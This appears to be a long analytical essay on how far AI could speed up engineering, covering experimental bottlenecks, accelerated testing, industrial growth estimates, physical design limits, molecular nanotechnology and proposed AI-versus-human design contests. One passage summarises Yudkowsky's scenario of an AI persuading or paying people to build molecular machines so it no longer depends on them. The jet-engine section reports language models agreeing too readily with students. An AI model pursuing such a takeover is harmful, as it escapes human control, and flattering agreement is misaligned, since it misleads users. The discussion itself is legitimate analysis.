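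He lists five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to be run in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Legislation and people's habits slow progress, and the laws of physics set absolute limits.

Amodei thinks AI would increasingly find ways around most of these limits. It could invent a faster experiment, for example, or help build a bigger accelerator. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade, partly because he thinks most progress comes from a few new tools and methods, which often could have been discovered years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks many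 such discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. Amodei doesn't claim that, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly an AI would find ways around them. His evidence comes from biology and may not carry over well to engineering. Although someone could have thought of using CRISPR years earlier, nobody could have known in 2016 how a GE9X compressor would look after thousands of flights.

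### Practice on real problems

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI shut in a data centre couldn't become superintelligent at most things, because AI gets good at what it can practise. It can practise programming because the internet is full of programs and a computer can test new ones. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job, so an AI that learned more efficiently from data would still lack the data it needed.

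Like Timothy B. Lee, Reed doubts that simulation solves this, because AI researchers can't tell whether a simulated task is a good substitute for one they don't yet understand. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An AI that practised designing pumps in a simulator with no sand in the water could earn ever higher scores while the seals in its real pumps kept failing. He also doesn't accept that the AI could simply invent a perfect way to learn on the job, since it would need varied real problems to find out which way worked best.

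Reed warns that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly. His argument is strongest for business and politics, where success depends on what other people want and do. Running a pump on a test rig shows much more clearly whether a design works. He also has in mind an AI with almost no contact with the outside world. An AI that could order parts and pay for tests would start getting real practice straight away. But his point still stands that practice has to happen in sequence, which takes time. An AI might need a year of failed seals to become good at designing them, even if it learned far more from each failure than a person would.

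### How much a superintelligence could learn from little data

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the same observations. In his story *That Alien Message*, a world full of Einsteins receives coded pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

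The physicist who writes as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Two falling apples don't visibly attract each other. The gravitational force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he had to build a delicate balance with very heavy lead balls and shield it from moving air. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, but thinks it would still have needed the experiments.

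Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, so he and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky also accepts that one yes-or-no answer can't be expected to rule out more than half of the possibilities. Suppose a seal keeps failing and there are 1,000 equally likely causes. Checking them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If each test ideally ruled out half of the remaining causes, ten would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. If an AI could use physics and old accident reports to reduce the list to eight, it would need only three such tests. But each test has to be able to distinguish between the causes, and a test with clean water can't show whether sand is making the seal fail.

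### Results from automated laboratories

Self-driving laboratories are already designed to need fewer experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes software that chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for automated equipment, analyses the result, updates its model and chooses again. Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. The program predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is, then picks one that is likely to give a good result or provide a lot of information.

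*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit of self-driving laboratories. It defines the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The median was 6. If 1% of possible recipes are good enough, random selection would need 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). A laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

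This is less impressive than it sounds, because most often the comparison was with random choice, and few studies compared against human experts. Most also replayed old data instead of running new experiments. In one simulated search for better palladium films, the program took 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones. The gains in physical experiments were often smaller. In a study of solar-cell films limited to 85 sets of conditions, the program found four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread its experiments evenly.

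Newer systems use language models to reason about the results. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents ran equipment that deposits thin films of a battery material. They tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would succeed, which helps expose a wrong theory. In 18 experiments, they made highly crystalline films and found that the best ones grow only between about 650 and 690°C. That is very few experiments, although a good human chemist might have done as well, and a thin film is much simpler than a pump.

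*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes another automated laboratory, which made and measured 352 samples of materials that air would damage. It also notes that AI can propose new materials far faster than ordinary laboratories can test them. Another limit, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), is that even a fully autonomous laboratory will miss a failure that nobody measures. For example, equipment that measures only how well a film conducts electricity won't detect that the film peels off after a month.

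The acceleration factor is a ratio of numbers of experiments, not of time, and this matters a lot for slow tests. Experiments have to run in sequence if each one is chosen using the result of the last. If each experiment takes an hour, cutting the number from 69 to 12 saves more than two days on a single machine. If each is an eleven-month endurance run, 12 in a row would take 11 years, while a company with 69 rigs could run all 69 at once and finish in eleven months. For slow tests, an AI might therefore gain more from extra equipment than from choosing tests cleverly.

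### Getting round slow tests

Running tests in parallel works well for some failures. If pumps fail at random, at a rate that doesn't change with age, 100 pumps running for 80 hours give as much information about that rate as one pump running for 8,000 hours. But if sand gradually wears away the seal, and the seal fails after 5,000 hours, none of the 100 seals will fail during the test. With careful measurement, an AI might still detect the wear after 80 hours and estimate when the seal will fail, but it would have to assume that the wear continues at a predictable rate.

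Engineers also speed up ageing with heat. If one chemical reaction causes the damage, testing at a higher temperature speeds it up by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin) and *E* is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction depends on temperature.

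A laboratory might test a rubber seal at 85°C to speed up the aging that would occur at its working temperature of 25°C. If the activation energy is 0.8 electronvolts, the seal ages 185 times as fast, and six days of testing represent three years of use. If the activation energy is actually 0.7, the seal ages only 96 times as fast, and the same six days represent about 19 months. A small error in the activation energy can therefore allow a seal to pass the test even though it will fail in half the required time. Heat may also start reactions that never happen at 25°C, and it doesn't reproduce the effects of sand. A superintelligence could choose better test conditions and combine several kinds of evidence, but it would still need some slow tests to check the fast ones.

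Another way is to choose a design that doesn't need the slow test. A designer can use an alloy that is already in the design code, run it cooler, or make the part thicker. Some pumps need no shaft seal because the motor turns the impeller magnetically through a sealed wall, although sand can then damage the bearings. The maker could also tell customers to replace the seal every six months, and would then only need to prove that it lasts that long. It could keep test pumps running after sales begin and lengthen the interval if the seals last. These choices make the product a little worse or more expensive, but might bring it to market years earlier.

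### Machines that build more machines

An AI that needed thousands of test rigs could build them if it had enough factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, think factories could multiply very quickly, in what they call an industrial explosion. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, perhaps doubling in number about once a year at first. Very small machines might eventually multiply faster.

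Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical output could grow, using American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and can therefore control robots, but that there is no other new technology. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and there would be nobody to work in additional factories. If factories could build robots to work in them, the economy could reinvest nearly everything it produces, and he finds that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

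The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has few suitable robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two more to double again.

His *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself if it weren't limited to existing technology. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels could grow. Today's systems take about a year or more, partly because they have to last for decades. Binder designs a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year, with batteries made from iron ore. Including the factories and the time needed to build them, he gets a minimum doubling time of 9 to 23 days, depending on how far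 the electricity has to travel and whether the system stores any.

Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis that calculates in this way how fast an AI workforce could build a specific technology. The analysis is a big improvement on comparisons with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, because readers can check its figures for materials and energy. But its result is an upper limit on growth based on energy alone, not a forecast. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

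Some of the assumptions that look weak matter little. Researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst lasts for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder says simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%. The panels might not last a year either. But an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow almost fiftyfold in three months, so panels that failed after three months would slow it only slightly. Replacing them would become a problem later, when growth stopped.

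The assumption of abundant robots and chips is much weaker. Binder acknowledges that these need longer supply chains and could limit growth more than energy does. His own method gives a rough idea of how much. If a sector has to invest its output some time before it gets anything back, its maximum growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* × *τ* × exp(*gL*) = 1,

where *τ* is its payback time and *L* is the delay, both in years. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*. Binder's tables give computing a payback time of 0.028 years, about ten days, so without delays it could double every week. If the delay is four months, roughly the time a factory takes to make an advanced chip, the doubling time rises to about 45 days. With a delay of two years, which is fast for building a new chip factory, it rises to more than five months. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but it is a long way from 16 days.

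Both estimates also assume that robots can do every job, which they are far from doing now. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This works if the remaining task is something like tightening bolts, but most of the freed workers would need years of training to polish mirrors for chipmaking machines.

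Fast growth also makes slow tests more important. If the number of machines doubles every year and a fault takes two years to appear, there will be four times as many machines by the time the first ones fail, and most of them may have the same fault. The AI could reduce this risk by using several designs at once, or by growing more slowly until the oldest machines have run long enough for such faults to appear.

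## How far designs can improve on human work

Even with unlimited factories and test rigs, an AI could improve on human designs only as far as physics allows. Engineers have brought some old technologies close to that limit, while others are still very far from it.

### A wind rotor and a computer chip

A wind turbine can't take all the energy in the wind, because air that gave up all its energy would stop behind the blades and block the air following it. If the rotor barely slows the wind, though, most of the energy passes straight through. In 1919, the German physicist Albert Betz worked out the best compromise. If the wind leaves at a fraction *b* of its original speed, it passes the rotor at the average of the two speeds, and the rotor takes this share of the energy:

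½ (1 + *b*)(1 − *b*²).

The factor ½ (1 + *b*) describes how much air gets through, and (1 − *b*²) describes how much energy each kilogram of air loses. If the wind leaves at half its original speed (*b* = ½), the rotor takes 56.3% of the energy. At a third, it takes 59.3%, which is the maximum, and at a fifth the share falls to 57.6%.

Good modern wind turbine rotors capture about 48% of the wind's energy. A perfect rotor would capture 59.3%, producing 23.5% more power (59.3/48 = 1.235). A real one would gain less, because some energy always goes into friction and into making the air swirl.

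Betz's limit applies to a single open rotor. Two rotors, one behind the other, can capture slightly more of the wind's power, and the calculated limit when such arrangements are allowed is two-thirds. Lengthening the blades is a simpler way to get more power. Blades that are 10% longer sweep 21% more area (1.1² = 1.21), so they would add nearly as much power as a perfect rotor would, but they would also be heavier and cost more.

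Computer chips have much more room for improvement. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that conventional silicon chips could eventually do about 200 times as many calculations per joule of energy as the chips of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, and chips have improved since. But even a remaining factor of 50 would be far larger than the gains of up to 14% that OpenAI reported on AMD's circuits. Most of that improvement would probably have to come from better transistors and wires, which someone would have to make and measure in a factory.

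### Cost, reliability and the choice of product

Customers rarely buy a turbine for its rotor efficiency alone. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023*, electricity from new onshore wind farms cost 11.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 3.3 cents in 2023, a fall of 70%. Raising a rotor's efficiency from 40% to 48% would cut the cost by only 17%, so most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, such as cheaper and larger turbines. A turbine's cost has a minimum because it needs some steel and copper, but no formula like Betz's gives that minimum, and a designer can lower it by finding a cheaper material.

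Reliability has no obvious limit short of never failing. If one pump in 100 fails in its first year, a better design might reduce that to one in 10,000. The share that survives the year would rise only from 99% to 99.99%, but the maker would deal with a hundredth as many failures.

An engineer can also ask whether the customer should build something else. Suppose the water utility loses 30% of its water through leaking pipes. If it cut the losses to 10%, it could deliver the same amount while pumping 22% less (0.7/0.9 = 0.78). That would save nearly as much electricity as replacing a 75%-efficient pump with a perfect one. An AI or human team that worked only on the pump it was asked for would miss this saving.

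### Chollet's ball

Apart from the physical limit on a rotor, there may also be a limit on how good an engineer can be. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from its experience. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is already almost perfectly round. He accepts that individual people haven't reached the bound and that machines will be faster and remember more, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

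Even a perfect mind needs about ten yes-or-no tests to find which of 1,000 equally likely causes made a seal fail. It would therefore save only about five tests if a good human team needs 15, but about 190 if the team needs 200. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to real engineering problems.

The bound also depends on which evidence the engineer collects. An engineer who cuts open a failed seal and looks at it under a microscope may find grains of sand, which would rule out nearly all other possible causes. Choosing a more informative test takes intelligence. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues in effect that someone still has to do the test, because a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. He is right, but an AI that chose its tests well would need fewer of them.

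### Can a notebook replace a bigger memory?

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell rejects Chollet's claim that tools can make up for people's limited memory. A notebook lets someone store 500 facts, but they can still think about only around seven at a time, so they may never notice a pattern that involves all 500. Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on the combined effect of many of its parts, and scientists with supercomputers had tried to predict it for decades before AlphaFold.

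An engineer designing a pump with 20 dimensions that affect each other has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider. Simulation software can calculate how any one combination will perform, but somebody has to decide which combinations to try. Engineers usually fix most of the dimensions early, so they may never find a better pump that differs from theirs in ten dimensions at once.

But people built AlphaFold, and biologists now use it as a tool, which is roughly what Chollet would expect. The argument shows that an AI could have a large advantage over a team with ordinary software, but not much of one over a team with the same AI, unless that team slows the work down by insisting on understanding every result.

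Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that nature may contain "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but that an AI could still use. Language seems to work like this, and he wonders whether plasmas and turbulent air do too. A team of people would struggle to find such laws because its members can share only patterns they can put into words. Smith makes clear that this is speculation, but if he is right, an AI may be able to improve some designs that look close to the limit by using laws that people can't understand.

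### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are near the limit in many tasks, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that many outcomes are partly random, so even the best predictor will have some error, which they call irreducible error.

Suppose a football team really has a 60% chance of winning. Forecasters often use a score that squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. The best possible forecast is 60%, which scores 0.24 on average, and even a superintelligence couldn't beat that. Someone who knows nothing about football and says 50% scores 0.25.

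Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at two tasks outside engineering: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI has since caught up, or nearly caught up, with people at forecasting. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A reply called *AI is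 not normal technology* treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or about to be. That seems premature for forecasting, because if the best people really were near the limit, you would expect AI to draw level with them.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much AI could improve on the best human forecasters. He imagined a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, and asked what probability the best possible AI would give it on average. If AI's lead over the best people were as large as the lead of prediction markets over simple statistics, the probability would be about 54%. If it were as large as the lead of chess programs over human champions, the probability would be about 62%. He admits these are rough guesses, and he gives a 70% chance that AI will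 go far beyond the best human forecasters.

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He helped run a study in which prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for film revenues. But in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that forecasting is the exception and that AI will eventually be far better than people at most other things. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could win their bet on elections and still be wrong about engineering.

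### Does the argument carry over to engineering?

Unlike an election forecaster, an engineer can change the thing she is predicting. Suppose a type of pump seal lasts 10,000 hours on average, and individual seals vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 hours. About one in 44 will fail before 8,000 hours, and nobody can tell which. If a designer raises the average to 12,000 hours and the spread stays the same, only about one in 30,000 will fail that early, even though the lifetime of any particular seal is as hard to predict as before.

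The argument applies better where engineers have to forecast something they can't control. A company deciding whether to develop a new aircraft engine has to guess what fuel will cost and what airlines will want in 15 years. A superintelligence might guess only slightly better than a good human team, but it could still reduce the risk by developing the engine faster, so that it had to forecast only five years ahead.

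Many design questions are also conditional, such as how likely a casing is to crack if its walls are 2 millimetres thinner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists still think AI is worse than the top human forecasters at conditional questions about politics and the economy. Those questions are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened if a different candidate had won an election. Engineers can often build both casings and test them until they break, so AI can learn from the results.

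The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress in AI, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it asks why the limit should happen to lie at the human level. In 1980, it says, people might have thought professional pundits were at the limit, and in 2010 they might have thought the same of the best individual forecasters, but teams then did better still. The group thinks forecasting is more likely to be near its limit than energy generation is. Parts of energy generation are already close to a limit, though, as the wind rotor shows. Still, evolution didn't select people for designing pumps or turbines, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they were nearly perfect at it. Where their designs are nearly perfect, as with rotors, it is probably because thousands of engineers have spent decades improving them.

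### Speed and numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowness of human thought doesn't matter in most areas, because few tasks need fast calculation or reactions. When a task does need them, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part. Their argument seems less convincing for design work, because a faster designer can try more alternatives before the deadline.

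Computer hardware leaves a lot of room to exceed the brain's speed. AI Impacts repeats Bostrom's comparison between a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a computer chip, which can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. A supercomputer can also be far larger than a brain, since it can fill a warehouse. These figures describe components and don't measure the speed of thinking, and a chip may need a great many cycles to do the work of one neuron. AI Impacts says it hasn't seen a careful accounting of how much room there is above human performance.

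Trying more designs helps, but the returns diminish quickly. Suppose the efficiency of independently designed pumps follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of ten will be about 3.1 points above average, the best of 1,000 about 6.5 and the best of a million about 9.7. Going from ten attempts to a million therefore only about triples the gain, and only if the AI can tell which pump is best. A search that learns from each attempt should do better than this, as NASA's antenna program did. Even a million copies of a mediocre designer would be a poor substitute for one designer with a better idea, such as a pump that doesn't need a shaft seal.

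### Molecular nanotechnology

The most extreme claims about room for improvement concern molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler first published the idea in 1981 and described it in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines far smaller than a bacterium, made of stiff, diamond-like materials, that would bring molecules together in exactly the right places to react. By his calculations, a desktop factory full of these machines could produce about its own weight in products every hour, with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it.

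Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that this was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he pointed out that the fingers of any machine that handled atoms would also be made of atoms. He said the fingers would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a reaction, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, work without gripping each atom separately. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that such biological machines need water and can't make many materials in it, such as steel.

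Smalley's point about fingers seems to miss what Drexler had proposed. His point about water is stronger, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things, but not that they can build diamond in a vacuum. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments.

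Yudkowsky uses molecular machines in his argument that superintelligence could be deadly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that persuades or pays people to make its first molecular parts, then uses those parts to build machines that don't depend on people. He calls this a lower bound, since a superintelligence might think of something better. The argument holds only if Drexler's machines are possible and an AI could get them working quickly, with few experiments and little help.

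titotal disputes this in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). titotal looked for research on the "diamondoid bacteria" that Yudkowsky mentions and found none under that name. Research on building diamond structures atom by atom consisted mostly of computer simulations, and the few experimenters who had tried hadn't got far. titotal therefore expects that even a very capable AI would need a long programme of laboratory work.

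Calculation alone is unlikely to remove that need. An exact description of 50 quantum particles that can each be in two states takes about a million billion numbers (2⁵⁰). Describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that often work well, and a superintelligence would presumably find better ones, but it would still need measurements to learn where they fail.

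Laboratories have made real progress on parts of the problem:

- In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.
- In 2003, a Japanese team pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back using mechanical force alone.
- In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours per bond, whereas a ribosome can make up to 20 bonds a second.
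- Other researchers have built moving arms out of DNA, and AI programs now help to design new proteins that work.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated a machine of Drexler's type that can build even one of its own parts. This is only weak evidence that such machines are impossible, because few people have worked on them, and with little money. Progress has been fastest with DNA and proteins, where AI has plenty of data to learn from and researchers can order samples cheaply. Bacteria can copy themselves in as little as 20 minutes, so molecular machines that reproduce quickly are clearly possible in water. A superintelligence with a good laboratory might therefore start with soft, water-based machines and work towards harder materials. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how many experiments that would take.

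## Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement, at least for existing AI systems, by giving an AI and good human teams the same product to develop, having the designs built, and testing which works better. Nobody seems to have done this. The design benchmarks don't include human teams, and OpenAI's voice-controlled device wasn't compared with a human team's design.

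### Designing a fair contest

Each project needs three entrants: an AI working alone, a human team with ordinary engineering software, and a human team that also has the AI. The teams should be experienced and have a good reason to win, such as a large prize. Otherwise people would probably argue about whether the baselines were too weak, as they did with Google's chip-layout program.

The organisers first choose a product that nobody sells, such as a sand-tolerant well pump that one person can repair with hand tools in an hour. They keep the brief secret until the start, so no entrant can prepare and no model can have been trained on a solution.

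Real briefs leave things out. Harvard Edge's *Why You Can't Benchmark AI for Hardware Like You Do for Software* (2024) gives the example of "Design a FIFO buffer", a circuit that releases data in the order it arrived. The request doesn't specify how much data the circuit must hold or whether both ends run on the same clock. In the pump contest, the brief might not mention sand, but the organisers, acting as the customer, would answer any entrant who asked about it. This would test whether the AI can find out what a customer forgot to mention.

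Before the test starts, the organisers fix the success criteria and give a sealed copy to an independent laboratory. A pump might have to deliver the required flow and survive 4,000 hours of sandy water, and the winner might be the passing pump that costs the water company least over ten years. Otherwise, supporters of either side could wait for the results and then choose the measure that favours it, such as the AI's speed or the reliability of the teams' pump.

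A recent chip claim shows why some of the tests should also be secret. The startup Architect Labs reported that a processor designed by its AI does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional one. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports a figure of 6.02 on the ten programs used to tune the design, but only 3.83 on the 15 held back until the end. The company hasn't manufactured the chip and won't name the processor it used for comparison, so nobody else can check the result.

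All entrants get the same budget and deadline, and may use the same foundries, machine shops and test rigs. They order through the organisers so that suppliers don't know who designed what. A good machinist often corrects a bad drawing without mentioning it, which would hide the designer's mistakes, so the shops must either make each part as drawn or record every question and correction.

The organisers log everything people do for the AI. Bolting on a casing because the AI said to is only manual labour, but mentioning that the casing looks thin contributes judgement, and changing the drawing is part of the design work. Readers can use the log to decide for themselves how much human help is too much.

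The independent laboratory then tests several copies of each pump, using sand the entrants haven't seen and without knowing whose pump is whose. Physical tests matter because an automated search often exploits quirks of a simulator instead of improving the design, as the online textbook MLSysBook warns.

Finally, the organisers count the full cost, including computing, failed prototypes and the time of anyone supervising the AI. If the AI's computing costs $5,000 but engineers spend 300 hours checking its files at $100 an hour, the design work costs $35,000. They can leave out the cost of training the model if many customers share it, just as they would leave out the cost of the human engineers' degrees.

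### Twelve wins out of fifteen

A single project would prove little, because either side might be lucky. If the organisers ran 15 projects and the AI beat the team that used ordinary software in 12 of them, luck would be a less likely explanation.

If the AI and the human teams were equally good, each project would be like a coin toss, and 15 projects would have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely outcomes. Of these, 455 give the AI exactly 12 wins, 105 give it 13, 15 give it 14 and one gives it all 15, for a total of 576. Chance alone would therefore produce 12 or more wins about 1.8% of the time. Eleven wins would be much less convincing, because chance would produce 11 or more 5.9% of the time.

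The calculation assumes the projects are independent. If all 15 were pumps for sandy wells, an AI with one good idea about seals might win every time. The projects should involve different kinds of product, and the AI should face a different team in each.

Twelve wins in 15 projects would also leave the size of the AI's advantage unclear, because with so few projects its long-run share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. The test could easily miss a real advantage too. An AI that would win 65% of such contests in the long run would win at least 12 of 15 only about 17% of the time.

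Comparing the AI working alone with teams using the same AI would show what people add. If the AI won 12 projects against ordinary teams but only seven or eight against teams using the same AI, the people in those teams probably neither helped nor hurt much. If those teams usually won, their people were still contributing something.

Even a clear win would show little about rare failures. If a fault affects one pump in 1,000, a test of 45 pumps has about a 96% chance of missing it (0.999⁴⁵). The laboratory would need to test about 3,000 pumps to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any contest to measure. Regulators rely on analysis and on tests of individual parts, and an AI's design would need the same kind of evidence.

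The contest also wouldn't show who is better at very large projects. Rare mistakes do far more harm in a product that takes 10,000 decisions than in one that takes 100, so a lead on pumps might not carry over to airliners. Developing 15 airliners three times each is impractical, but the organisers could run contests with products of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parts and see whether the AI's lead grows or shrinks.

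Fifteen projects with three entrants each would produce 45 designs. At $200,000 per design, the total cost would be $9 million, a small fraction of what a company spends developing one advanced chip.

### MIT's jet engines

The JARVIS Challenge, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2026, was probably the closest thing to such a contest so far. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes how 31 undergraduates in seven teams set out to build small jet engines with AI as their main engineering partner. Each engine had to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on Jet-A, an ordinary aviation fuel, and complete five 60-second runs. The teams could choose any design, materials and manufacturing method.

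The students could use professional design software, MIT's workshops and outside suppliers. They also had almost unlimited use of leading language models through Parley, an MIT platform that let the organisers see every prompt and its cost. Staff reviewed each team's progress weekly but tried not to give away answers.

MIT AeroAstro says that four weeks were allowed for the whole engine. But according to a photo caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), those weeks covered only designing the engine, then building and testing a small version of its combustor, where the fuel burns. The complete engines therefore probably took longer.

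One team withdrew in the first week, and three became finalists. Fast and Fractured, who had no experience with gas turbines, used AI heavily to compare designs. They were the only finalists whose small combustor lit on the first attempt. But when they ran their complete engine, its rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winners, 811 Crew, had resisted using AI. Their engine started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust. MIT AeroAstro doesn't report how much thrust, or whether the engine completed its five runs.

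AI helped the students summarise textbooks, learn software and find alternative designs. It became less useful in the second week, when they began detailed CAD work. The models' answers contained invented facts and errors about how physical things behave, and they agreed too readily with students' suggestions, so the students had to check them. Elizabeth Tupaj of 811 Crew concluded that AI "can't do design". The models also found suppliers who weren't interested in working to the tight schedule. The suppliers who delivered were ones the students already knew, so a fair contest would give everyone the same suppliers.

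811 Crew, the team that avoided AI, won, but that doesn't show that AI made the other teams worse. Some of its members had taken classes on gas turbines, and younger students generally used AI more. Zachary Cordero, one of the professors, said results correlated strongly with year of study. So AI might have helped every team that used it and still have looked harmful. Another professor, Andreea Bobu, thought that 811 Crew's scepticism had slowed them down, and that the fastest team was both experienced and a heavy user of AI.

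Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering and that manufacturing was the main limit on the pace. The suppliers' delays fit his conclusion about manufacturing, but his conclusion about AI is mostly his judgement, because no comparable teams worked without it. If the organisers repeat the challenge, they could learn much more by randomly choosing which teams may use AI, and by entering a team of students who do only what an AI tells them.

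### A desk lamp and a model car

Keil ran a smaller test, LuxoBench, in which he asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 to help him build an interactive desk lamp. He found that the models weren't yet ready to do serious hardware engineering by themselves, although he sees steady improvement. Building a lamp is closer to a real project than a CAD exercise is, because the electronics have to work inside the mechanical structure. But Keil designed the test himself and doesn't seem to have given the task to a human team.

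Another test, BuilderBench, has agents work out how to build block structures with a simulated robot. Princeton AI's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that models from around the start of 2026 failed BuilderBench's hard tasks and rarely came up with new ideas to test.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will be announced. To qualify, the system must, among other things, be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. A copy of the site's question list from 26 July 2026 shows a median forecast of 8 November 2030. The median has moved by years before, so the exact date doesn't mean much.

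The same system must also pass a long conversation test and exams in programming and general knowledge. It can't meet all the criteria until it can build the car, so consistent forecasters should expect the car by late 2030 or earlier. That would be impressive progress for robots, but it would show little about engineering, because the kit's designers have already made sure the parts fit.

### Estimating how hard a technology would be

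Contests can't test an AI that doesn't exist yet. To assess such an AI, Epoch AI proposes defining a technology, stating some assumptions about AI, then estimating the time and resources needed. Its example is a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. The assumptions might be that an AI can do any remote worker's job and runs on one Nvidia H100 chip.

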